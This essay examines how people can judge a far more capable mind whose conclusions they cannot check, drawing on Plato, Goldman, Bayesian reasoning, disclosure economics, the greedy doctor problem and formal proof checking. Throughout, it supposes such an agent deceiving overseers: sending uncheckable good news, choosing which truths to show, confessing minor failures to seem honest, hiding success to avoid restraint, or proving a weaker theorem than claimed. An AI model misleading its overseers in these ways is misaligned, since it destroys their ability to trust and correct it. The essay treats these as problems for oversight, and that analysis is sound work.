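# How to judge minds and civilisations more capable than your own when you cannot check their conclusions

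## The problem of judging a mind more capable than your own

People often have to judge someone who understands more than they do. A patient decides whether to believe a surgeon, and a juror decides which of two engineers to believe about why a bridge fell. Philosophers have written about such cases since antiquity, nearly always about human experts. Judging becomes harder as the gap in understanding widens, and it is hardest when one mind surpasses the other at almost everything and the weaker mind knows little about the stronger one except what the stronger one chooses to tell it.

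Suppose a mind more capable than ours grew out of a human community, left, and now sends a short message home every few years. In the latest message, it claims that it has dropped most of its original projects, that it has taken up others it cannot explain in terms its readers would follow, and that things are going very well. Someone at home, the assessor, has to judge whether the distant mind, the agent, is in fact doing well. A report is anything that the agent, or someone describing it, tells the assessor.

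The assessor has to judge whether the agent is competent, whether it is honest, and whether its aims are good. An incompetent agent might sincerely believe that its new projects are succeeding when they are not. A dishonest agent might know that they are failing and want to hide this from everyone at home. An agent with bad aims might be succeeding, and telling the truth about it, at something that nobody should want done.

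In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle traced bad advice to nearly the same causes. Some advisers hold false opinions because they lack good sense. Others hold true opinions but, because of bad character, do not say what they think. Still others are sensible and upright but lack goodwill towards their hearers, and so may not recommend the course they know to be best. Goodwill is narrower than good aims, since the agent could wish the assessor well and still value the wrong things.

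A string of correct predictions is evidence that an agent is competent, but it gives the assessor almost no information about what the agent wants. Competence can even make honesty harder to establish, because a more capable agent would also be better at deceiving.

### Telling the doctor from the pretender

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates argues that nobody outside a craft can test a claim to possess it. He is discussing temperance with Critias, who takes it to be a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates asks whether someone with only this knowledge could tell a real doctor from a pretender. He argues that such a person could see that the doctor has some science, but not that it is medicine. To find that out, the examiner would have to ask whether the doctor speaks truly and acts rightly in matters of health and disease. Nobody can judge this without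 knowing medicine, so only a doctor can examine a doctor.

Socrates's argument depends on the step about following up. A patient who knows no medicine cannot tell whether a prescription was well chosen, but can often tell whether the fever went down. Socrates does not consider this in the passage, and the main modern answer to him starts from it.

Later in the dialogue Socrates turns to aims. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the examination works perfectly, so that nobody can falsely pass as a pilot, doctor or general. People would then be healthier and safer at sea and in war, and they would have better shoes. Socrates denies that they would therefore do well and be happy, and gets Critias to agree that happiness depends on the knowledge of good and evil. Without that knowledge, medicine would still produce health and shoemaking would still produce shoes, but nobody could count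 on these things doing people good. Likewise, an assessor with a flawless test of competence could establish that the distant mind was competent, but would still not know whether its aims were worth pursuing.

### Five sources of evidence about experts

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) framed the modern discussion with the case of a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has to decide which to believe. Scientists can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's claims with their own views on the subject. The novice has no views on it, or none that seem reliable, and will not become an expert before having to decide.

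The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman accepts that these reasons are usually out of reach. But even a layperson who has none of them can have evidence that they are good, and Goldman lists five places to look for it.

1. The arguments that the experts give. A novice often cannot assess the premises, but can notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves rebuttals unanswered. This is a fallible sign, since a well-coached witness can put on the same show.
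2. Agreement from other experts. An extra voice adds weight only if its owner was more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one. A guru's thousand obedient followers add nothing to the guru.
3. Appraisals by people competent to judge the experts, including the appraisals behind degrees and professional accreditation.
4. Interests and biases. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who in 1999 compared published studies of new cancer drugs: 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.
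5. Track records, which may be the best evidence a novice can get, in the cases where a novice can get it.

The list works better for a juror, who has two experts from the same profession to compare, than for someone assessing a far more capable mind. An agent far ahead of everyone may have no rival to answer it, no peer to agree with it and nobody fit to accredit it. In that case the assessor has only its arguments, its record and whatever they can learn about its interests. Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, separates the question of whether somebody is a genuine expert from the question of which of two experts is better. With a single agent, the assessor usually has to settle the first question. The assessor may also be part of the problem. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) criticises the literature following Goldman for assuming that novices are competent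 and unbiased, which real ones often are not.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Chess shows how a person can know something definite about a superior mind without following its thinking. Take Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A weak player who could predict each of its moves could play as well as it does, simply by making the predicted move every time. Weak players cannot play that well, so they cannot predict the moves. In its general form, which comes from Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a collaborative reference site, the claim is that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. (Vernor Vinge was a novelist who wrote about the difficulty of imagining minds greater than one's own.)

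Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives a counterexample that shows why the condition about perfect play matters. In noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the basic strategy can hold a perfect player to a draw, however intelligent that player is. There is also an unstated condition about time. One reader of the site objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and get every move right. That is true, but it would take far too long to be useful.

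A weak chess player who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move will still bet heavily on it to win. Being unable to predict a more capable agent's moves while being fairly sure of the outcome they lead to is called Vingean uncertainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* examines what it means to believe that an agent is more capable when you cannot predict its moves. A weak player asked for Kasparov's next move can only name the best move they can see, and would name the same one for an ordinary grandmaster. Believing that Kasparov is stronger than the grandmaster therefore changes the player's prediction about who wins without changing their prediction about any move.

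A commenter on the thread *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* found nothing remarkable in predicting that Deep Blue will win without predicting its moves. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, yet everyone knows that a long run will come out near half heads, and the coin is not intelligent. But the forecast for the run follows by arithmetic from the forecasts for the single tosses, whereas the forecast that Deep Blue will win does not follow from the forecasts for its single moves. Suppose there are 20 legal moves and the weak player, having no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, gives each a probability of 5%. A second machine picks its moves at random, using exactly the probabilities the player assigns. The player expects the same from both machines on each move, but expects to lose the game to Deep Blue and to beat the random machine. A strange move by Deep Blue also suggests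 that it has found something better than the player could see, while a strange move by the random machine is probably a blunder. The player's expectations differ because the player also knows that Deep Blue's program selects moves for their tendency to win.

A spectator can expect Deep Blue to win because its aim is known. The rules fix what counts as winning, and everybody assumes that Deep Blue is trying to win. If a strong player might be trying to lose, to please a child or to collect on a bet, the player will still probably get the result they want, but a spectator can't tell which result that is. The same problem arises with the distant mind. It is far more capable than anyone at home, but without knowing its aims, we can't presume that its baffling projects will turn out well.

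Chess also has a visible outcome. Anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, even if they could not have predicted it. But if the players adjourn halfway through and the stronger one says they have a winning position, a weak spectator cannot confirm this, however long they study the board.

The assessor cannot tell from the messages home what the agent is aiming for, because it has changed its projects, and no result has arrived to inspect. In those conditions, the agent's superior capability supports only the prediction that it will probably achieve its aim, whatever that is.

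Someone who cannot understand a design may still be able to judge it by its result. In Arbital's example, a person in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river. They would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because they lack the facts that explain why it works. If someone built the machine and ran it, they would feel the cold air, but until then they could not tell a brilliant design from a worthless one. Being baffled by a design is also no sign that it is good, since a program can surprise people by searching among options they find hard to think about, even if it is less competent than they are overall.

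### Whether it takes an expert to use the tests

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, published in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, Levy (2024) argues in effect that the difficulty Socrates raised also applies to Goldman's five criteria. Levy agrees that people use the criteria and that the criteria pick out real signs of reliability, but he argues that using them well enough to settle a live dispute already takes expertise.

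Agreement among experts is the clearest case of evidence that takes knowledge of the field to interpret. It counts to the extent that the experts are independent, but scientists constantly have to rely on one another. Co-authors typically cannot replicate each other's part of the work, and a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. How much dependence is healthy varies from field to field, and judging the right amount takes knowledge of the field. In a debate, a well-prepared lobbyist will outshine a genuine expert who argues badly. Each side accuses the other of being in somebody's pay, and it takes inside knowledge to see why the tobacco industry's research money was corrupting in a way that public grants are not. Even a good track record needs interpreting. If the new brake pads work, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

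Levy compares the novice who passes judgement anyway to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who judges questions outside their own field, and thinks the novice is at least as unreliable. On his account, people who apply the criteria are extending trust they already have, from a university to its graduates or from a journal to the claims it prints. People who start by trusting the wrong institutions can apply the criteria just as carefully and end up believing the wrong people.

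Grundmann is less pessimistic but accepts much of this. He doubts that laypeople can tell expertise from rhetoric in a debate, finds track records useful only in some disciplines, and points out that nobody can count the experts who agree without first knowing who the experts are. He proposes trusting science, when it is working properly, to select competent members. This does not help with an agent that no human institution selected. Levy's objection is stronger here than in the cases he discusses, because someone assessing the distant mind may have no established trust to extend.

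One reply is that people can test some claims without any expertise. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether that was true, but on the day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. If somebody keeps making such claims and keeps being right, onlookers can infer that this person has some special way of knowing, even if they have no idea what it is. Similarly, people who don't know how to fix a car can see that somebody else has got it running. Luck is a poor explanation for success when there are very many possible answers, as there were when engineers had to choose the steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon. If this is right, Socrates was wrong to suppose that only a doctor can check a doctor's claims.

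Levy accepts that plain tests sometimes work. He writes that he has little hope of understanding how a large language model functions, but he can easily see whether ChatGPT is working or producing nonsense. He argues that such tests seldom help when people need them, because people have usually already settled the disputes that a plain test could settle. This seems fair for a dispute like the one over climate change, where interested parties have worked for years to obscure the record. The argument is weaker for an agent that nobody has yet examined, because people can still run the plain tests on it.

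The brake pad example raises a more serious worry. The onlooker confirmed one thing but wanted to know another, and an agent with something to hide could make sure that onlookers can confirm only successes that don't settle what they want to know. The eclipse and car repair examples also bear mainly on competence. The reply has yet to show that tests requiring no expertise can assess an agent's honesty, let alone its aims. This has to be shown for each method, starting with the bare report, before the assessor has checked anything.

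## What a report from a more capable agent is worth as evidence

The distant mind reports that things are going very well. Even before they check anything, the people at home can work out how far this report should change their minds. They compare the probability that the mind would send it if it were true with the probability that the mind would send it if it were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, they should multiply their prior odds by this ratio. If they start at even odds and the ratio is 4, they should end at odds of 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%.

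If a report is equally probable whatever the truth is, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it gives you no reason to change your beliefs. The economist Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral. An agent's cheerful message is neutral if the agent would send it in any circumstances.

### The honesty ceiling

Suppose the agent is honest with probability h. An honest agent reports what it believes, and its belief is correct with probability c whether things are going well or badly. A dishonest agent always says "all is well".

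If things are going well, the good report arrives when the agent is honest and right, or when it is dishonest. That has probability hc + (1 − h). If things are going badly, the good report arrives when the agent is honest and mistaken, or when it is dishonest, which has probability h(1 − c) + (1 − h). The likelihood ratio of "all is well" is therefore:

(hc + 1 − h) / (h(1 − c) + 1 − h)

With h = 0.7 and c = 0.9, the ratio is 0.93 divided by 0.37, or about 2.5. An assessor who began at even odds should now be about 72% confident that things are going well. Raising the agent's competence to 1 increases the ratio only to 3.3 and the confidence to 77%. Raising its honesty to 0.95 instead, with competence still at 0.9, increases the ratio to about 6.2 and the confidence to 86%.

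| Probability that the agent is honest | Ratio if c = 0.6 | Ratio if c = 0.9 | Ratio if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1.5 | 8.3 | 100 |

Competence can't lift the ratio above 1/(1 − h). An infallible honest agent never sends false good news, but a dishonest one still does, and the agent is dishonest with probability 1 − h. When an agent is far more capable than the people at home, they may already take its competence for granted, so the value of its message depends mostly on its honesty, which they know much less about. If greater capability also makes an agent more likely to deceive, the extra capability may add nothing to the message's value as evidence. For example, an infallible agent with h = 0.6 gives a ratio of 2.5, the same as the fallible agent with h = 0.7.

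The value of c also depends on more than skill. The formula gives the assessor the information they want only if "well" means what the assessor would mean by it. An agent with strange aims might report, honestly and accurately by its own standards, that its projects are going well, when the assessor would be appalled by them. That report counts as an error here, so a brilliant agent can have a low c.

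In this model, a report of failure is stronger evidence than a report of success. Only an honest agent reports failure, so h cancels out and the likelihood ratio in favour of failure is c/(1 − c). With c = 0.9, that is 9 to 1, however much we doubted the agent's honesty beforehand.

Repeated good reports add surprisingly little evidence, because a dishonest agent can easily send them all. Suppose the true situation stays the same and an honest agent's mistakes are independent from one message to the next. With h = 0.7 and c = 0.9, one good report has a ratio of 2.5, two together have a ratio of 2.8, and ten have a ratio of only 1.8. The ratio falls because an honest agent that errs one time in ten would probably have sent at least one bad report among the ten, even if all was well. An assessor who treated the ten reports as separate pieces of evidence would multiply their ratios and get about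 10,000.

The weakest assumption is that a dishonest agent always says "all is well". In this model, a single admission of failure proves that the agent is honest, so its next good report has a ratio of 9. A clever dishonest agent would therefore confess to something minor. Once the assessor allows for that, a confession is weaker evidence of honesty, and the assessor needs some other way to estimate h.

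### True statements that somebody else has chosen

An agent can mislead without lying by choosing which truths to report. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and says, truthfully, that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

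The calculations support his claim. If the speaker decided before flipping to report those three flips whatever they showed, three heads are strong evidence, and the probability is 89%. If the speaker reports three heads chosen at random whenever there are at least three, the report is nearly worthless as evidence, because either coin will usually produce at least three heads in ten flips, and the probability is 59%. If the speaker's rule is to mention every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%.

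The listener should therefore ask how likely this speaker would be to say these words if the coin favoured heads, and how likely if it did not. The distant mind might send home accurate recordings of three thriving projects. If it chose those three from ten, the other seven could all be disasters.

Selection can even make favourable evidence count against a claim. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, a note on the statistics of persuasion, considers a listener who knows that a source holds back its weaker arguments. If the source produces a weak argument, the listener can reasonably infer that it had nothing better and become less confident in the claim. Milgrom found a related pattern in a model of a salesman whose customer can take in only a few facts. In one equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone), the salesman shows the most favourable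 facts, and the customer assumes that each hidden fact is no better than the worst one shown. Similarly, if an assessor knows that the agent has shown its three best projects, and the weakest of them is mediocre, the assessor should conclude that all the others are mediocre or worse.

This inference requires some idea of how much the agent had to choose from. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which an expert publicly commits to one test, and may then run more in private and reveal only the results it likes. In the model, the private tests make a difference only when the listener does not know how many the expert could have run. If a false claim passes a test one time in twenty, a pass is good evidence when the agent ran the test only once. But an agent that could run it twenty times and show one pass would have a pass to show 64% of the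 time even though the claim was false. People can guess from a human laboratory's budget how many experiments it ran, but they have little basis for guessing how many a far more capable mind could run.

The assessor still should not ignore a message merely because somebody selected its contents. Yudkowsky warns that "this argument was filtered" can become an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome evidence, and an assessor who raises it only against reports they dislike is filtering too. He thinks filtered evidence is most dangerous when someone hears an argument for the first time and from one side only, as the people at home do with every message.

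### When silence is bad news

Selective reporting is less of a problem if the assessor can learn from what the agent leaves out. In 1981 two economists argued that, under certain conditions, a well-informed seller cannot gain by keeping quiet.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box containing between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may not lie, but may say as little as they like. If the seller announces "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

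If buyers paid an average price for every unlabelled box, a seller with 100 apples would lose money by leaving the box unlabelled, and so would label it. That would lower the average for the remaining unlabelled boxes, so a seller with 99 apples would label theirs too, and so on down, until only sellers of empty boxes had no reason to. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but cannot misreport it. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

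This argument applies to the distant mind only under several conditions, and the assessor has to check each of them. If they all hold, an agent that could show it was doing well would show it, so one that sends only "things are going very well" must be doing badly.

The first is that somebody can verify the disclosure. Grossman points out that a doctor can easily state which medical school they attended and how many malpractice suits they face, and a patient can confirm both. The patient might need four years of medical training to understand the doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers. The doctor could say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" instead, but nobody could verify it. The wider the gap in understanding, the more of the agent's knowledge is like the ulcer research, too hard to explain to the people who would need to check it.

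Grossman suggests that sellers can offer a warranty when quality is too hard to verify but failure is easy to see. A buyer who cannot judge how well a car is built can still tell when it breaks down. When warranties are possible, buyers become suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. The distant mind could do something similar by staking something it values on an outcome that people at home can observe.

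A party may also keep moderately good news to itself when revealing it is costly, as Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026) note when reviewing the research on disclosure in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*. But according to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure remains a possible outcome as long as the cost of revealing a piece of information never exceeds what the party gains by not looking like the worst case.

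Silence is also weaker evidence when the agent may have nothing to reveal. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, letting buyers suppose that the tests showed nothing. Suppose a project is equally likely to have succeeded or failed, and the agent reveals successes and hides failures. If the agent is certain to know the result, its silence means the project failed. If there is an 80% chance that it knows, the probability of success given silence is 17%, and if there is a 50% chance, it is 33%. Milgrom acknowledged that his model avoids this difficulty by assuming that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

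The argument also assumes that the agent wants to look as good as possible. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) gives a counterexample in which a buyer who values something highly does not want the seller to know this before setting a price. The distant mind might likewise stay silent about a success so that people at home underestimate it, perhaps because they would make demands on a more successful mind or try to restrain a more powerful one.

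People tend to read too little into silence, even when it is bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which informed senders could disclose or withhold what they knew. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. A society that hears from the agent every few years and never learns what was true gets no such feedback.

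The assessor can still use the argument selectively. It is weak for projects the agent says it cannot explain, since explaining them may be impossible or take a great deal of work. It is much stronger for things the agent could easily show and people at home could check, such as a list of the projects it has dropped. The assessor has reason to be suspicious if the agent discussed such things in earlier messages but now avoids them.

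### Talk that nobody can check

Much of what the agent sends will be cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener cannot verify. In the standard analysis, published by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, such messages can still carry information, but how much they carry depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

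In a simple version, things are going somewhere between 0 (terribly) and 100 (perfectly) for the agent, and the assessor thinks every level is equally likely. The assessor wants an accurate estimate, but the agent wants that estimate to be 10 points too high, perhaps to spare the people at home some worry.

The agent cannot credibly report the exact level. If the assessor believed the figure, the agent would add 10. An assessor who knew this would subtract 10, the agent would then add 20, and precise figures would lose their meaning. A vaguer message can still be informative. Suppose the agent says only "poor" when the level is below 30 and "good" when it is above 30. The assessor's best estimate is the middle of each range, so 15 for "poor" and 65 for "good". At a level of exactly 30, the agent would like the assessor to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. At any lower level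 it prefers the assessor to believe 15, and at any higher level 65, so it has no reason to misuse either word.

As the agent's bias grows, the range for "poor" shrinks, and it disappears when the bias reaches 25 points. After that, the agent's reports carry no information about the level, even though both sides still agree that a higher level is better. An agent that wants the assessor to believe the best whatever the facts is past this point.

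One reason an honest-seeming agent might be vague is that, when its interests differ from the assessor's, a vague message may be the most informative one the assessor has grounds to believe. An agent can also distort its reports out of kindness. The result depends on the size of the bias, not on whether the motive behind it is good or bad.

### Advice that the client cannot judge afterwards

The patient in Section 1 could not assess a prescription but could tell whether the fever went down. But with some services, which economists call credence goods, the buyer cannot tell whether the service was needed even after receiving it. One example is the work of Levy's mechanic, who fitted new brake pads that the car may not have needed.

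Bester and Dahm, in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, distinguish two ways this goes wrong: undertreatment, where the service is too limited to solve the problem, and overtreatment, where the client pays for more than they needed. Clients often discover undertreatment because the problem persists, but they may never discover overtreatment, since they end up well either way. Bester and Dahm cite an estimate by Berwick and Hackbarth that overtreatment wasted between $158 billion and $226 billion in American health care in 2011.

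The textbook remedy is to let the expert earn the same profit on every treatment, so that there is no financial reason to prefer one. This works when diagnosis takes no effort, but when it does, the expert can guess instead and collect the same profit. Bester and Dahm show that a client can do better by employing one expert to diagnose and another to treat. The diagnosing expert earns little if a cheap treatment fails, and so has a reason to look carefully. The treating expert earns a lot in that case, which makes the total bill high enough that the client has no reason to pretend a successful treatment failed.

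Their solution depends on the client knowing whether the treatment worked. This is easy enough for a patient with a bad knee, but much harder for a society whose adviser recommends measures against a danger that only the adviser can detect. If the danger never appears, the measures may have worked, or there may never have been a danger.

### The greedy doctor

The greedy doctor problem is a thought experiment about relying on an expert whose conclusions you cannot check and whose motives you cannot trust. A rich patient with no medical knowledge wants to know when they are ill. The doctor can diagnose perfectly but cares only about money, and is clever enough to exploit any weakness in the contract. The patient has to find a way to pay the doctor that produces true diagnoses.

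Simple contracts fail. A doctor paid for each illness found will find illnesses whether or not the patient is sick, and paying for clean bills of health creates the opposite problem. A flat fee gives the doctor no reason to examine anybody. If the fee depends on a measurement such as heart rate, the doctor will improve the measurement in whatever way is easiest. Paying for each year the patient survives also fails, because the doctor could collect by keeping the patient in a coma.

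The patient could then seek a second opinion. If both doctors earn a fee whenever they agree, they can both say "ill" every time. A cleverer scheme pays the first doctor only when both say "healthy" and the second only when both say "ill". Now neither doctor wants to give the same answer every time, because the other would earn nothing and stop cooperating. The patient's true condition, which both can see, gives them a convenient way to take turns, but they could earn just as much by alternating between "ill" and "healthy" regardless of the patient, or by both reporting the opposite of what they find. Forbidding them to talk would not prevent this, since each doctor can work out from the payments what the other said. They may also fail to cooperate at all. *Ensembling the greedy doctor problem*, a forum post, argues that the doctors would end up choosing their diagnoses at random, because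 each prefers to agree on a different answer.

Another proposal adds a detective, who sees the past diagnoses and tries to predict the next one. The detective earns the fee if the prediction is right, and otherwise the doctor does. This punishes any pattern, including "always ill" and strict alternation. If illness is as random as a fair coin toss, a doctor can stay unpredictable by reporting the truth, but also by reporting its opposite or by tossing a coin instead of examining the patient. If illness is rare, the scheme rewards tossing a coin far more than honesty. Suppose the patient is healthy on 95% of visits. The detective will predict "healthy" every time, so an honest doctor will earn the fee on 5% of visits, while one who tosses a coin will earn it on half.

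*Ensembling the greedy doctor problem* tries to make second opinions more reliable by using a large group of people. The patient assembles the group and sends everyone to both doctors. The doctors earn a fee only if their diagnoses match for every person, and earn nothing if they call everyone ill or everyone healthy. If they cannot communicate, each has to choose the pattern of diagnoses they expect the other to choose, and the post argues that the true diagnoses are the most obvious remaining pattern.

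Readers of the post found others. The doctors could call the first person ill and everyone else healthy. They could also rank everybody from sickest to healthiest and call all but the healthiest ill, which would bring in more treatment fees. One reader objected that doctors share textbooks and diagnostic guides, so the surest way to match each other is to apply the standard rules and ignore anything unusual about the patient. The scheme would then reward doctors for following the rules and penalise a brilliant one who saw what the rules missed. This is a common error, a mistake that several agents share because they have the same sources or training. It is especially damaging here because the patient wanted an expert for the cases that the rules do not cover.

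All these schemes pay for some feature of the diagnoses, such as agreement or unpredictability, and the doctors can produce that feature without telling the truth. No payment depends on whether the patient is ill, because the patient cannot find out. The people at home have the same problem if they try to reward the distant mind for honest messages.

### How the ability to check changes the expert

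The greedy doctor's patient can never check anything, but *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models a client who can pay to check an expert's advice. The expert posts prices for a minor and a major treatment, sees whether the client's problem is minor or major, and recommends a treatment. The client can then buy a test of any accuracy before deciding, and more informative tests cost more. Cheating means recommending the major treatment for a minor problem.

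When checking costs nothing, the expert is honest, because the client would catch any lie. But the expert charges as much as each treatment is worth to the client, so the client gains nothing overall.

When checking is prohibitively expensive, the expert is still honest, because the client randomly refuses recommendations of major treatment often enough to make cheating unprofitable. In Kim's numerical example, the expert makes a profit of 2 by treating a minor problem honestly and 4 by passing it off as a major one, so the client has to refuse half of all major recommendations. Since all the refused recommendations were true, half the people with major problems go untreated.

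When checking is possible but costs something, the expert sometimes cheats. If the expert never cheated, the client would have no reason to pay for tests, and without tests the expert could cheat safely, so neither full honesty nor a complete absence of checking can last. The expert lowers the price of the major treatment enough to make testing and then buying worthwhile for the client, and both do better than if checking were impossible. Kim concludes that cheap but imperfect tools for checking experts, such as AI diagnostic software, should benefit clients even though some cheating continues.

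This is a theoretical result about one expert who already knows the answer, and nobody has shown that real doctors or mechanics behave this way. But it exposes a simplification in the formula for "all is well", which treated the agent's honesty, h, as a fixed trait. In Kim's model, whether the same expert is honest depends on the prices and on what the client can find out, and making checks cheaper does not always make the expert more honest. An assessor who estimates h from the agent's past behaviour should therefore ask whether the agent expected to be checked then and whether it expects to be checked now.

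The distant mind's inexplicable projects resemble the case where checking is effectively impossible and the only way to keep the expert honest is to refuse at random. Refusal works on Kim's expert because the expert loses a sale. It would work on the distant mind only if that mind still wanted something from home, such as resources or permission.

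## Checking the claims that can be checked

The people at home can test some of the distant mind's claims without knowing anything about its motives. If it sends two numbers and says they are the factors of a much larger one, anybody can multiply them to see whether that is true. A claim is checkable if the assessor can establish its truth without relying on the agent's word. Doubts about the agent's honesty make its unsupported reports less useful as evidence but don't affect the result of such a check.

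### Why checking can be easier than finding

Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes most people several minutes of trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes seconds. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. In 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, using about as much computing as one processor core could do in 2,700 years. A laptop can check the result by multiplying the two factors in far less than a second.

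A filled-in sudoku is similar. The solver may have tried hundreds of possibilities, but the checker only has to confirm that each row, column and box holds the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed digits are unchanged. Complexity theorists, who study how much work problems take, put such problems in a class called NP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, like the completed grid, that somebody can check in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that finding a certificate is sometimes far harder than checking one, though nobody has proved it.

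If the agent says that a puzzle has no solution, it has no completed grid to show. It could list everything it tried and where each attempt failed, but for large puzzles the list can grow too long for anyone to read, and nobody knows a general way to shorten it. A claim to have found the shortest route through forty towns is hard to check for the same reason. An assessor can add up the length of the route, but has to rule out every other route to confirm the claim. In chess, the claim that White can force a win covers every reply Black might make. With 30 possible replies at each turn, a plan ten moves deep has to deal with about 590 trillion sequences.

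Some claims of this form do have short certificates. In 1975 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime number has a short proof that it is prime, so an assessor can confirm that a number has no factors other than 1 and itself without an exhaustive search. Interactive proofs, in which the assessor questions the agent, make still more claims checkable. But much of what people at home most want to know is hard to certify. The distant mind can show that a machine works by running it, but has no similar way to show that none of its projects will ever harm anyone, or that no better plan was available.

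### Claims that become plain later

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice has no way to tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can find out. He argues that a statement is esoteric or exoteric only relative to somebody's position, so the same statement can change from one to the other. This lets novices test an expert on a claim that they can eventually check but that took special knowledge to make. The forecast of the Santa Fe eclipse is esoteric until the day of the eclipse and exoteric from then on, and the astronomer earns credit for having known it while it was still esoteric.

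Waiting is therefore one way to check a claim, but the answer may come too late. A society that has to decide this year whether to act on a warning cannot wait a century to see whether the predicted event happens. Waiting also fails for statements that Goldman calls semantically esoteric, which novices cannot assess because they do not understand the words. The distant mind might forecast that some quantity will double within a year. If nobody in the society knows what the quantity is, nobody will be able to tell at the end of the year whether it has doubled.

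A better instrument can also let an assessor check a claim they couldn't check before. The most powerful such instrument is a program that checks mathematical proofs, and the history of the Kepler conjecture shows why mathematicians wanted one.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills more of space than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74%. The claim covers infinitely many arrangements, so stacking real oranges could not prove it. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It reduced the problem to a finite number of cases and used a computer to check them. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and several gigabytes of programs and data.

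The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave the proof to twelve referees. After about four years, they had found no fatal error and reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but that they could not check all of the computer calculations. They were exhausted before they had covered everything, and the journal published the paper on that basis in 2005.

Hales was not satisfied, and had already begun a project in 2003 to rewrite the proof in a formal language so that a computer could check every step. He and about twenty colleagues finished in 2014 and published *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* in 2017. Verifying one set of inequalities took roughly 5,000 hours of processor time. The formal version did not follow the 1998 text line by line, because Hales had since reorganised the argument. It removed the doubt about the theorem but did not show that every page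 the referees had read was right.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker such as Lean, which most recent work uses, breaks a proof into small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small core program called the kernel checks each step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

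Formal proofs let a weak assessor check a very strong agent. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI system Claude. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the proof came as Lean code, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. No person could read it all, but a computer can check it, and the statement of the theorem takes only a few lines.

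Somebody still has to read those few lines, and the definitions behind them, to check that they mean what was intended. In Lean, subtraction on the counting numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a person who forgets this can write a formula that looks right but means something else. A theorem can also be true only because it applies to nothing. The kernel will accept a proof of any claim about "every even prime greater than 2", because there are no such primes.

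Even careful people make such mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes a team that translated statements from 50 papers into Lean by hand, reviewed them, and then had AI systems look for mistranslations. The team had made mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another seven cases the theorem was false as printed, usually because the paper had left out a trivial assumption. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of mistranslations by October 2026.

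An agent could mislead people without getting an invalid proof past the proof checker's kernel. It could prove something slightly weaker than it claimed and rely on nobody reading the formal statement closely. Assessors can protect themselves by writing the formal statement before they see any proof and having people who are independent of the agent review that statement.

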